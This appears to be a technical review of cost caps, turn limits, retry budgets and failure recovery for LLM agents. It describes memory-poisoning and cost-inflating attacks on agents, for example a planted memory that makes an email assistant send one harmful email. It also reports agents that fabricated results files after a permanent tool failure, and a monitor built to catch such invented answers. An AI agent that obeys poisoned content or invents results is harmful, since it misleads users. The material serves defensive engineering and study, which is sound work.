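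The coding agent OpenCode, like Anthropic's toolkit, has no built-in limit on steps or cost, according to *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), whereas other frameworks commonly stop after 5 to 20 tool calls by default. A developer who switches frameworks may therefore go from a cap that interrupts ordinary work to no cap.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected public reports of agents that spent more than their users intended. Khan searched the GitHub issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed incidents. Most of the other 47 are requests for a spending limit or statements by maintainers that their project lacked one.

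In the most expensive incident, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another spent $235 in four days because Claude Code kept compacting its context in a loop. Khan sorted all 110 reports by their main cause.

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that the user couldn't see or that the software miscounted | 22 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data that kept growing | 13 |
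| No way to set an overall budget | 12 |
| Work handed to several agents at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software dropped without warning | 6 |
| Images and other media that used unexpectedly many tokens | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second rater agreed well with Khan on the type of each report (kappa 0.84) but only moderately on its cause (0.44). The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for signs of such problems. Khan separately checked 20 popular projects, chosen without regard to cost problems, and found similar reports in 12.

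Khan found no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. The study's method made this finding almost inevitable, because people rarely file bug reports about overruns that a cap prevented.

### Where a cap has to sit

A cap works only if it counts everything it is meant to limit. In one of the reports, a token limiter didn't run on every pass through the agent's loop. In another, a component that monitored the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single model call. A limit on the agent's own turns would not count that call, or the separate model calls that some memory systems make to extract facts.

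The harness should therefore count spending at the point where it sends requests to the model provider. The main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the components that summarise and monitor its work all have to send their requests through that point. For an agent that uses a single provider, Khan recommends a spending cap enforced by the provider's servers, if available, because no bug in the harness can bypass it.

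The order of the steps matters too. Many tools add up the cost after a response arrives, so they can only refuse the next call. Khan's design reserves the money first:

1. The harness estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output.
2. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the harness refuses the call.
3. Otherwise, the harness subtracts the estimate from the budget and sends the request.
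4. When the response arrives, the harness replaces the estimate with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

The harness doesn't return the reserved amount if the call fails, so a loop of failing calls uses up the budget and stops. A counter that recorded only successful responses would let the loop continue.

Reserving also prevents several agents from spending the same money. Khan gave three agents a shared budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent needed one model call, which the harness estimated at 31 units but which cost 23. When the harness checked the budget before each call but recorded the cost afterwards, all three calls were checked against the full 60 units and went ahead, costing 69 units in total.

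| Rule | Budget | Agents that ran | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record the cost afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Reserve from the shared budget | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split the budget equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split the budget equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The two safe rules prevented overspending but also blocked work that fit within the budget. Sixty units were enough for two calls. With a shared budget, the first reservation left only 29 units, so the harness refused the other two agents. If it had made them wait, one more could have run, because 37 units remained after the first call finished. An equal split gave each agent 20 units, less than the estimate for a single call.

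### Turn limits as a substitute for money limits

Khan also tested whether existing frameworks could keep a looping agent within a budget of two cents. For the test, Khan set limits of 20 steps in LangGraph, 5 iterations in CrewAI and 4 turns in AutoGen. All three overspent in each of 30 runs, as did two tools that tracked spending but checked it after each call. The design that reserves money before each call never overspent.

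The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they are little better evidence than a single run. In 160 more varied runs, Khan's design again stayed within budget and made no wrongful refusals. A lower turn limit would also have reduced spending, so the comparison mainly shows that the same number of turns can cost different amounts. Checking the budget after each call usually allows one call too many, which matters for a budget of two cents but hardly for one of five dollars.

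Reserving too much money for each call can end useful work early. Khan's default estimate was 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. In a trial on Rig, an agent framework, the harness had a budget of $0.05 and allowed 22 calls before refusing the other 18. The 22 calls cost $0.0404, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more at the average price. Counting tokens with the provider's tool brings the estimate close to the actual cost but delays each call by about one to two seconds.

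The guarantee doesn't extend to reasoning models, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that exceeds the output limit the harness used in its estimate. For these models, Khan treats reservation as a backup to the provider's own limits on reasoning.

### What a cap costs in completed tasks

Suppose an agent would complete 1,000 tasks without a cap, and 5% of them would take more than 40 turns. A 40-turn cap would lose those 50 tasks unless the agent is told the limit and finishes them sooner.

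The saving can be much larger than 5%, because the harness resends the history with every call. If each turn adds the same amount of text, a run of *n* turns processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times that amount as input. For example, 950 of the tasks might take 20 turns each and the other 50 might take 80.

| | No cap | 40-turn cap |
|---|---|---|
| Input for the 950 short tasks | 199,500 | 199,500 |
| Input for the 50 long tasks | 162,000 | 41,000 |
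| Total input | 361,500 | 240,500 |
| Completed tasks | 1,000 | 950 |

The cap reduces input by a third and completed tasks by a twentieth. However, about a sixth of the remaining input goes into runs that the harness cuts off before they finish. The cap also saves less money if the provider discounts text it has recently processed (caching). If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the cap saves about a quarter instead of a third, ignoring output costs.

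The example assumes that every long run would have succeeded, but in practice long runs often fail. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that successful coding runs tended to end earlier than failed ones and were less likely to come near the $4 budget. Where this holds, the number of tasks lost to a cap is smaller than the number of runs it cuts off.

A cap on turns can stop runs that would otherwise finish. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested how the wording of a request affects the cost of coding tasks. An initial cap of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, even though the median run took between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the task. When the cap was raised to 120, 108 of these finished. Most were probably correct, since the agent solved at least 86% of all runs on each of the five tasks. The lower cap most often cut off runs with brief instructions, because the agent needed more turns to work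 out what to do. In an ordinary product, such a cap would mainly affect users who write short requests.

A turn cap may barely reduce task completion in short conversations. In *MEMAUDIT* (2026), by Ma, Zhou and colleagues, a simulated user asks an assistant for everyday help, and the conversation ends when the user is satisfied or the turn cap is reached. The assistants completed nearly every task, even without memory.

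### Telling the agent its limit

An agent that doesn't know its limit can't plan for it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* limited one of its agents to 120 commands and added a running count to every tool result, because without the count the agent tended to use all its commands exploring the code and submit nothing.

How the harness handles reaching the limit also affects whether the user gets anything. It could reserve a final model call to summarise what the agent has found and what remains, instead of returning only an error. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK on handling this situation gracefully: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

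Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured how a running count of tool calls affects agents that research questions online. The agents had a search tool and a tool for opening pages, each with its own cap on calls. After every tool result, a component called Budget Tracker showed the agent how many calls to each tool it had used and how many remained. It also included advice at the start on how to act as the budget ran down.

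The next table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching.

| Running count | Cap per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

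With the count, a cap of 10 gave about the same accuracy as a cap of 100 without it, at 31% lower cost. When the cap was 10 in both cases, the agent with the count spent more, opened nearly twice as many pages and answered more questions correctly.

Differences of about two points are close to the variation between repeated runs, but at a cap of 100, the count raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

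Raising the cap from 30 to 100 without showing the agent a running count hardly changed how many searches it made. It usually stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second system, BATS, which checks each proposed answer and uses the remaining budget to continue or start again. With a cap of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent. Stopping at the first answer that passed its own check saves money on easy tasks, but on these hard ones it reduced the score to 18.7%, a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers.

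### Turn limits for coding agents

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) tested turn limits with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. The agent has to write a patch (a code change) that passes the benchmark's tests. Without a limit, the models performed as follows:

| Model | Tasks solved | Median turns | 75th percentile of turns | Total cost |
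|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 52 | 64 | $585 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 29 | 45 | $408 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62% | 50 | 66 | $322 |

Gao and Peng then set each model's turn limit at the 75th percentile and added a reminder of the remaining turns after every tool result. The limit would have cut off about a quarter of the runs if the agents had worked as before. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, while the share of solved tasks changed little.

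Gemini had the largest saving and solved slightly more tasks, but the increase of just over 3% is only two or three tasks out of 100, so it could be chance. When the limit was set at the 25th percentile, which was 19 turns for Gemini, its performance fell sharply, while Claude and GPT 4.1 declined more gradually.

Every agent with a limit also received reminders, so the study doesn't separate the effects of the two. Some of the runs that the limit cut off would have failed anyway. The agents also had up to three attempts at producing a patch, so one that reached the limit with nothing to submit may have been able to try again. With the same limit but no reminders or further attempts, agents could complete fewer tasks.

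A third version of the agent started with a low limit and received one extension if it hadn't finished. Gao and Peng report solve rates similar to or better than those with a high fixed limit, and a further saving of 12% to 24%. They attribute the saving to better allocation of turns to difficult tasks. But an agent can finish before it reaches a fixed limit, so one that ignored the reminders would behave the same with 50 turns from the start as with 40 and an extension of 10. If the total allowance was the same, the extra saving must have come from agents finishing sooner when they saw fewer turns left, or from chance.

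The money saved also depends on token prices. Gao and Peng calculate their totals using the full rate for every input token. According to *TurnCost*, that overstates the cost of an agent's run about sevenfold when caching works nearly perfectly. Since caching mainly reduces the cost of long runs, a turn limit may save a smaller percentage than Gao and Peng report.

Later methods aim to stop an agent when further effort is unlikely to help, instead of after a fixed number of turns. *EET* (2026) bases this decision on experience from earlier tasks. With GPT-5-mini, it reduced the cost of running the coding agent Mini-SWE-Agent by 19%, while the share of solved tasks rose from 55.6% to 56.6%.

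*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined a simpler signal, whether the agent's own tests pass. In SWE-agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, two-thirds of the cost came after its tests first passed. The later work corrected 24 failing patches and broke three correct ones.

| When the harness stops the agent | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | 59.9% | −5.4 points |
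| After two passes | 54.2% | −2.8 points |
| After four passes on the same patch | 32% to 35% | −0.6 to 0.0 points |

The strictest rule saved about a third of the cost with almost no loss. It requires a test that the agent can run, which coding tasks usually have but tasks such as writing an email don't. The best setting also depends on the agent. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler program, 80% of patches didn't change after the first pass, compared with 55% to 58% in SWE-agent, so stopping early would interrupt useful work less often.

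### Why call caps do little against poisoning

A planted memory may need only one permitted call to cause harm. Piet and colleagues limited their email assistant to 50 steps, but most of their attacks on Gemini still succeeded because the attacker needed only one outgoing email. Even a cap of one email per session would allow that email, and a cap of zero would block the tool entirely. A higher cap can still limit the damage from an attack that needs many calls, such as one that forwards the whole inbox message by message.

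*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 classes of attack on eight agent designs, all using the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 91 questions that require combining several facts. A run counted as broken if its record showed that the agent had exceeded its authority or budget, or that hostile content had changed its goals or answer. Attacks meant to run up costs broke 62% of runs on average, the highest rate of any class, while poisoned documents broke 47%.

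The researchers then loosened one setting at a time, such as the retry limit or the range of allowed tools. The rate for cost attacks rose from 58% to 81%, while the rates for poisoned documents and for attacks on the agent's plan changed by less than 10 points. This is consistent with budgets limiting waste but not false beliefs.

The study's figures contradict one another, however. It gives the average rate for cost attacks under standard settings as both 62% and 58%, but classes only three of the eight designs as breaking in at least 30% of runs under these attacks. Even if those three broke in every run, the average would be below 57%. For direct prompt injection, it classes all eight designs as breaking in at least 30% of runs, but reports an average under 20%. The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular rate.

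Puppala and colleagues also switched off individual features in two of the designs. Turning off writes to persistent memory reduced breaks caused by poisoned documents and attacks on the plan by up to 35%. Turning off retries made cost attacks succeed less often, though the paper gives no figure. It also doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the agents completed after either change.

A cap on tool calls or turns limits the bill an attacker can run up, but it can also give the attacker a way to keep the user's task from being finished. For example, a web page can send the agent from link to link until the agent reaches its cap.

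## Retry budgets and what an agent keeps after a failure

Repeated retries were the most common cause of budget overruns in Khan's catalogue, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports. A retry budget limits them directly by counting only attempts after the first. A long task that goes well never uses it up, whereas a cap on all calls could end the same task early. When an agent retries, the failed attempt normally stays in its context, but the harness can remove it or replace it with a short note.

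### Backoff, budgets and circuit breakers

Engineers who run large websites were limiting retries long before LLM agents existed. In an example from *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, a server can handle 10,000 requests per second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the programs that sent them retry a second later. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, and a second later it rejects 300. Eventually it may crash, and the servers that take over its work may then crash too.

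Backoff slows this down by making programs wait before they retry. With exponential backoff, the wait grows after each failure, for instance from one second to two and then four. Google's engineers also randomise the waits, because programs that failed at the same moment would otherwise all retry together.

A retry budget limits the number of retries. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a program may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a data centre is rejecting most requests, the three-attempt limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level. Adding the 10% limit reduces that to about 1.1 times.

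After a set number of failures, a circuit breaker blocks every call to a service for a while, then lets one through to test whether the service has recovered. Google uses a more gradual version. Once a program has attempted twice as many requests in the last two minutes as the server accepted, it starts rejecting some of its own requests before sending them. A lower threshold would reduce the server's load further, but the program would take longer to detect a recovery.

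These rules need some adjustment for agents. A share of 10% makes sense for a program that sends thousands of requests, but in a task with 18 calls it allows only one retry. A developer could instead calculate the share across all users' agents. A broken calendar tool could then use up the retries that the email tool needs, so each tool should have its own allowance. Sharing information about failures across agents also makes a circuit breaker useful. Once a few agents have failed to reach the calendar, the harness can notify the others, which can then look elsewhere or inform the user. However, tasks that need the calendar will keep failing until the next test call, even if the calendar has already recovered.

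### How retries multiply

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. In Google's example, a database is overloaded, and the three layers above it (a backend, a frontend and the code in the user's browser) each try up to four times. One click can then cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database.

An agent can have the same structure. When the assistant replies to Dana, the mail library may try four times before it reports a failure, the harness may call the library four times, and the model may request the reply four times. The mail server could receive 64 attempts, but the model would receive only four failure reports, and a cap on the model's tool calls would count only four.

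Under Google's rule, only the layer directly above the failure should retry. If its retries fail, it returns an error indicating that the layers above should not retry. In an agent, the harness or the library beneath it is the better place to retry after a temporary fault, because waiting and repeating a call doesn't require the model. Retrying there uses no tokens and leaves no failed attempts in the context. The model is needed only if the call has to change.

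### Which failures a retry can fix

The same retry can be useful, pointless or harmful, depending on what went wrong.

| Failure | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The mail server is overloaded | Wait and repeat the call |
| Fixable | The call has a misspelt address | Correct the call, then send it |
| Permanent | The user has no access to the calendar | Stop and tell the user |
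| Reported failure, but the action happened | The server sent the email and its confirmation got lost | Check before doing anything else |

A retry budget treats all failures alike, so an agent can spend it on calls that could never succeed. tianpan.co (2026) cites a benchmark of 200 tasks in which 466 of 513 retries, or 90.8%, went to tools that didn't exist. A budget would have limited these retries, but a harness that checked each requested name against its list of tools could have avoided them and kept the budget for real faults.

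Models often misjudge which kind of failure they face. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games played by clicking on a screen. In one game, the player moves screws into free holes to release boards. Once the holes are full and no board can come loose, the level is lost, but the game only rejects further moves and doesn't indicate the loss. The researchers placed GPT-5.6-Sol in 24 such positions. In two-thirds of the runs, it took the rejected moves for missed clicks and tried other targets. It recovered in only 8 runs. When an added sentence stated that the board required recovery, it recovered in 23.

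The opposite mistake is giving up on a temporary fault. Woo and colleagues tested how open models react to a failed tool call. When the error message was in its usual place, the tool result, five of six models retried after at most 37% of temporary errors. The researchers then built a layer that recognises failures from their wording and adds a sentence of guidance, such as that a retry should succeed or that retrying won't help. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points in larger ones. On another benchmark it made no measurable difference.

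The layer gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors, the wrong guidance for 4% and none for the rest. A program given the type of each fault outperformed the layer by 16.8 and 18.5 points. A real harness doesn't have perfect information about faults, but it has more information about its own tools than their error messages contain, and it can pass that on to the model.

Guidance also seems to make agents more likely to report permanent faults instead of inventing results. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the guidance, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 7.7 requests and reported the problem in 67% of runs, while Qwen3-32B averaged 3.8 requests and reported it in 50%. The unguided agent also wrote a results file in 33% of Qwen3-8B runs and 50% of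 Qwen3-32B runs, and it must have invented the contents.

### The retry-contamination model

A failed attempt that stays in an agent's context may make the next attempt more likely to fail. Yang (2026) models this effect in *Why Retrying Fails*. A task consists of *T* tool calls, and an attempt succeeds only if every call does. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability, ε₁, after a failed attempt. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability *p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T* the first time and *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T* on every retry.

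The task remains unsolved after *K* attempts only if the first attempt fails and all *K* − 1 retries fail too. The chance of success within *K* attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)

Yang applies this to figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent, which makes a coding agent, reports that its agent solved 76.1% of the benchmark's 500 tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance, the agent should have solved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%, within three. Yang's model gives the reported 81.2% when *p*₁ is 0.113, which would mean that a failed attempt in the context cuts the next attempt's chance of success from 76% to 11%. Assuming eight tool calls per task, the error rate per call rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

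If that were right, clearing the context would be a defence that needs no extra attempts. Yang calculates that three attempts would then solve 21% more tasks, because clean retries would return the success rate to 98.6%.

### Why the fit proves little

Yang reports that the model matches the data to within 0.001, but *p*₁ was chosen to produce the 81.2%, which is the only figure the model has to explain. The formula could have matched any result between 76.1% and 98.6% equally well. Yang's simulations don't test the explanation either, because they generate attempts using the model's own rules and so only check the algebra.

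Verdent allowed "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't state whether earlier failed attempts stayed in the agent's context. The company relates this measure to developers who work through trials and rollbacks, and a rollback might well have removed the failed attempt from the context.

Differences in task difficulty can explain the figures without any contamination. Suppose the agent always solves 73.1% of the tasks and has an 11.3% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt. Its success rate is then 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three, even if it starts each attempt with an empty context. The retries do badly because only hard tasks need them. Both explanations give the same success rate for any number of attempts, since the chance of failure in the difficulty example, 0.269 × 0.887^*K*, equals the contamination model's 0.239 × 0.887^(*K* −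 1). More attempts therefore wouldn't help distinguish them, and only an experiment that changes the context while keeping the task the same could.

Yang's comparison data show the same gap for coding agents that started each attempt fresh. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if the attempts were independent. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, against a prediction of 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in task difficulty and treats them as a separate phenomenon. But they are about twice as large as Verdent's, so difficulty could easily account for Verdent's as well. Fitting the contamination formula to USEagent would give a *p*₁ of about 7%, which would look like severe contamination even though the agent never saw its failed attempts.

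The advice that clearing the context always helps is no stronger, because it follows from the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀. Yang also derives a formula for the ideal number of steps in a task under a fixed budget of tool calls, but developers should not use it because the derivation is wrong. It replaces the chance that the first attempt fails, 1 − (1 − ε₀)^*T*, with the chance that it succeeds, (1 − ε₀)^*T*, and makes a similar substitution for the retries. With 100 calls and a constant error rate of 10%, the formula's ideal is ten attempts at a ten-step task. Under Yang's own model, all ten attempts would fail about 1.4% of the time, while 100 attempts at a one-step task would practically never all fail.

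### Experiments that keep or clear the history

Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of experiment needed to test Yang's argument. They took 24 failed attempts at the screw puzzle by GPT-5.6-Sol, reset the board each time, and let the agent retry under three conditions. The failed attempt was either removed from the context, kept in full, or replaced by a summary the agent had written. They also repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with three models.

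No retry completed the level under any condition, in 126 attempts. Clearing the context therefore isn't enough to make an agent complete a task it doesn't know how to solve. The result doesn't show that history is harmless, because contamination can't lower the completion rate of a level that the agent can't complete even with a clean context.

The first move differed between conditions in 20 of the 24 cases, yet 79% of retries ended in the same dead end as the original attempt. Agents with the full history ended there at least as often as agents without it. The summaries were little help because they were wrong about the cause of the failure. In all 24, the agent blamed clumsy execution or missing observations and did not mention that the free holes had run out. In 15, it recommended resuming the failed attempt.

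To detect an effect on completion, researchers need tasks that the agent can normally solve. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, chose 30 tasks with simulated tools, such as booking travel or managing files, which Qwen3 30B had completed in three out of three trial runs. They then caused one temporary failure in each run and compared four ways to recover:

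- Restart from the user's first message, with an empty context and the tools reset.
- Roll back to the user's latest message, restoring both the conversation and the tools to that point.
- Resume from the failure with an error notice.
- Resume with an error notice that also describes the tools' current state.

The next table gives the results for a tool error late in the task. Energy per correct run is the total energy of all runs, including the failed ones, divided by the number that ended correctly.

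| Recovery | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 of 30 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Roll back | 27 of 30 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |
| Resume with the tools' state | 26 of 30 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Resume | 24 of 30 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |

In separate runs without a planned failure, the agent completed 84 of 90 tasks, the same 93% success rate as after a restart. Resuming did worse, but a gap of four runs in 30 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Early failures give stronger evidence that resuming does worse, because it then succeeded less often than restarting in all three model families tested. Task difficulty can't explain this difference, since the agents attempted the same easy tasks with both methods. But the retained context may not be the only cause, because a restart also undoes any mistake the agent had made in the tools'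 data.

Restarting repeats work, so it pays off mainly when little has been done. If *S* is the energy already spent, *E* the energy of a complete run, and *p*_R and *p*_K the success rates of restarting and of resuming, restarting uses less energy per correct run when

*S* < (*p*_R / *p*_K − 1) × *E*

This assumes that resuming needs only the energy for the unfinished part of the task. With success rates of 28 and 24 in 30, restarting saves energy only when the failure comes in the first sixth of the task. The measurements fit this pattern, with restarting using 22% less energy per correct run after early failures and resuming using 24% less after late ones. Rolling back to the user's latest message was the best compromise for tool errors on this model.

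Woo and colleagues isolated the effect of the history more cleanly, though only for a single failed call. In both conditions, a new message described the error and advised the model what to do. The harness either kept the failed call and its result above this message or removed them. Removing them lowered the share of correct next actions by 3.8 percentage points in seven models with 3 to 35 billion parameters and by 1.9 points in six larger ones. Both differences favoured keeping the record, but they were within the five-point margin the researchers had set for treating the conditions as equivalent.

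They also inserted errors into real sessions of a coding agent. One model chose the correct action in 55.6% of cases when the failed call was kept and 51.1% when it was removed. That difference could be due to chance. A second model chose correctly in 57.8% of cases with the failed call kept and 45.6% with it removed. The cases came from only six sessions, so they are weak evidence about other agents.

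Where the advice appeared sometimes mattered far more. When the harness removed the failed call and added the advice to the user's original request, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after a permanent error in 2% of cases, compared with 95% when the harness changed nothing. With Llama 3.1 8B, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect in 60 cases. When the advice came in a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Rewriting the history without testing the change on the model in use could therefore make an agent keep calling tools when it would otherwise have stopped properly.

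These studies conflict less than they seem to. The record of a failed call is short and accurate, and without it the model may make the same call again. The record of a failed attempt at a whole task also contains the model's wrong reasoning, and experiments on self-conditioning have shown that a model's own wrong answers can lower its later accuracy. It therefore seems sensible to remove the long failed attempt but keep a short note of what failed. The harness should write that note from the tools' responses, because the model's summary may preserve the misunderstanding that caused the failure.

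Clearing the context can also make an agent repeat an action. If the agent has already sent Dana a reply, clearing the attempt from its context erases the agent's only record of sending it, so the next attempt may send the reply again.

### Checking before repeating an action

Even with its full history, an agent can't tell from a timeout whether the reply reached Dana. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a harness that checks whether an action has happened before retrying it. When a tool returns an unclear error, the harness waits briefly and then runs a read-only check of the current data. If the action has already happened, the harness reports success, and if it hasn't, the harness repeats the call. If the result is still unclear, it waits and checks again, within the retry limit.

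The check has to cover everything the action was supposed to do. If the server saved an invoice without its amount, a check that looked only for the invoice would wrongly report success. A developer therefore has to write a check for each kind of action. For an email, the harness could search the sent folder for the reply. If the harness runs this search rather than the model, the mailbox's contents stay out of the model's context, and the search need not trigger a rule that blocks outgoing email after the agent has read the inbox.

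The harness also labels each call with an idempotency key, which identifies one intended action. A server that supports these keys stores the ones it has processed and doesn't repeat an action if the same key arrives again, so a retry is safe even if the first call arrived late. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period.

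Deriving the key from a message's contents works well when the harness repeats a call exactly. It is less reliable when the model requests the action again, because the model may word the reply differently. That would change the key, and the server would treat the second reply as a new message. A harness could avoid this by giving each step its own key, regardless of the wording, but it would need a way to recognise that two requests belong to the same step.

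Mansoor and colleagues compared their harness with an agent that was told to retry without checking. Both used Gemini Flash-Lite and could retry each action once. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulated tools produced timeouts after the action, delayed updates, partial results and conflicts at three levels, with timeout probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35%. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

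| Task and fault level | Success without check | Success with check | Duplicates without check | Duplicates with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

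Checking first reduced duplicates in every setting and, unusually for a defence, never lowered the success rate. Most of the benefit on the invoice task would not show up in success rates alone, because the agent that didn't check nearly always reached the right final result but often wrote it twice.

A run could contain a duplicate and still count as a success. With high faults, the harness that checked first succeeded in 100% of its runs, even though 20% of them contained a duplicate. If duplicates had counted as failures, success on the customer task would have been at most 80% with the check and at most 28% without it.

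Another test, on the customer task with medium faults, included an agent that checked but never retried.

| Method | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if necessary | 72% | 28% |

Here the two rates add up to 100% in each row, which suggests that duplicates did count as failures. Most of the improvement came from the check. The retry added nothing measurable, possibly because a check that reads outdated data can miss a completed action and trigger a second one. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their evidence is limited to two simulated tasks with checks written for the purpose. An agent that never retries would also do worse where more calls fail outright.

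### When the budget is too small

Failures are common enough that a strict retry budget can end many tasks that would have succeeded with more retries. Panigrahy and colleagues cite data from thousands of organisations in which about one in twenty model requests failed in February 2026. One of their tasks, a road trip, takes 18 model calls. If each call fails 5% of the time and an agent gives up at the first failure, it will abandon 60% of such tasks.

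For the following figures, we assume that every failure is temporary, each retry has a 50% chance of success, and failures are independent.

| Retries allowed per call | Tasks abandoned | Extra calls per task, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.6 |

Allowing three retries per call lets about half of all tasks finish that would otherwise fail, and adds fewer than two calls per task on average. A 10% retry budget would allow only one retry for the whole task, which still leaves 41% of tasks unfinished. During a long outage, failures cluster and immediate retries achieve less, so waiting between retries helps more than allowing more of them.

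A large retry budget is wasteful when faults are permanent, because the agent uses every retry and still fails. A harness that detects permanent faults can block those retries and allow more for temporary faults. For actions such as payments, it can require a check before each retry instead of switching retries off altogether as Puppala and colleagues did in one of their tests.

An agent may also leave much of its retry budget unused. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), agents with different memory designs could choose which of their failed drawings to retry. They retried 11% to 35% of them, and 11% to 38% of those retries succeeded. Retrying raised the agents' overall success rates by only 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points. A larger budget would have changed little, because the agents never retried most of the failures they left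 unsolved.

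## Checking tool results, undoing damage and isolating it

An agent can total half a revenue table with one successful tool call and no retries, then report the wrong figure without coming near any cap or budget. Catching that error requires checks on tool results and answers. Limits also can't reverse damage. If a supplier's false bank details get into memory on Monday and the user notices on Friday, the agent may already have made payments and written new notes based on them. Cleaning up requires a way to undo the damage, and separating users, tasks and agents can limit how far it spreads.

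### A monitor that checks answers

Kaynar and colleagues, who deliberately broke tools to see how agents respond, also tested a defence against invented results. They added a monitor that combines ordinary code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once a tool error has appeared, the monitor reviews each later step and can add a correction to the agent's next turn, such as a reminder that a permission error won't clear on a retry. It can step in this way up to five times per run. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

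- For totals, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the results differ.
- Code searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
- In the remaining cases, the model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

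The agent can revise a rejected answer once, so it can still complete the task after a wrongful rejection. Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the checking into code because an earlier version, in which the model judged whether an answer was invented, performed badly. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

| Outcome on runs with a planned fault | No monitor | Final checks by code only | Full monitor |
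|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

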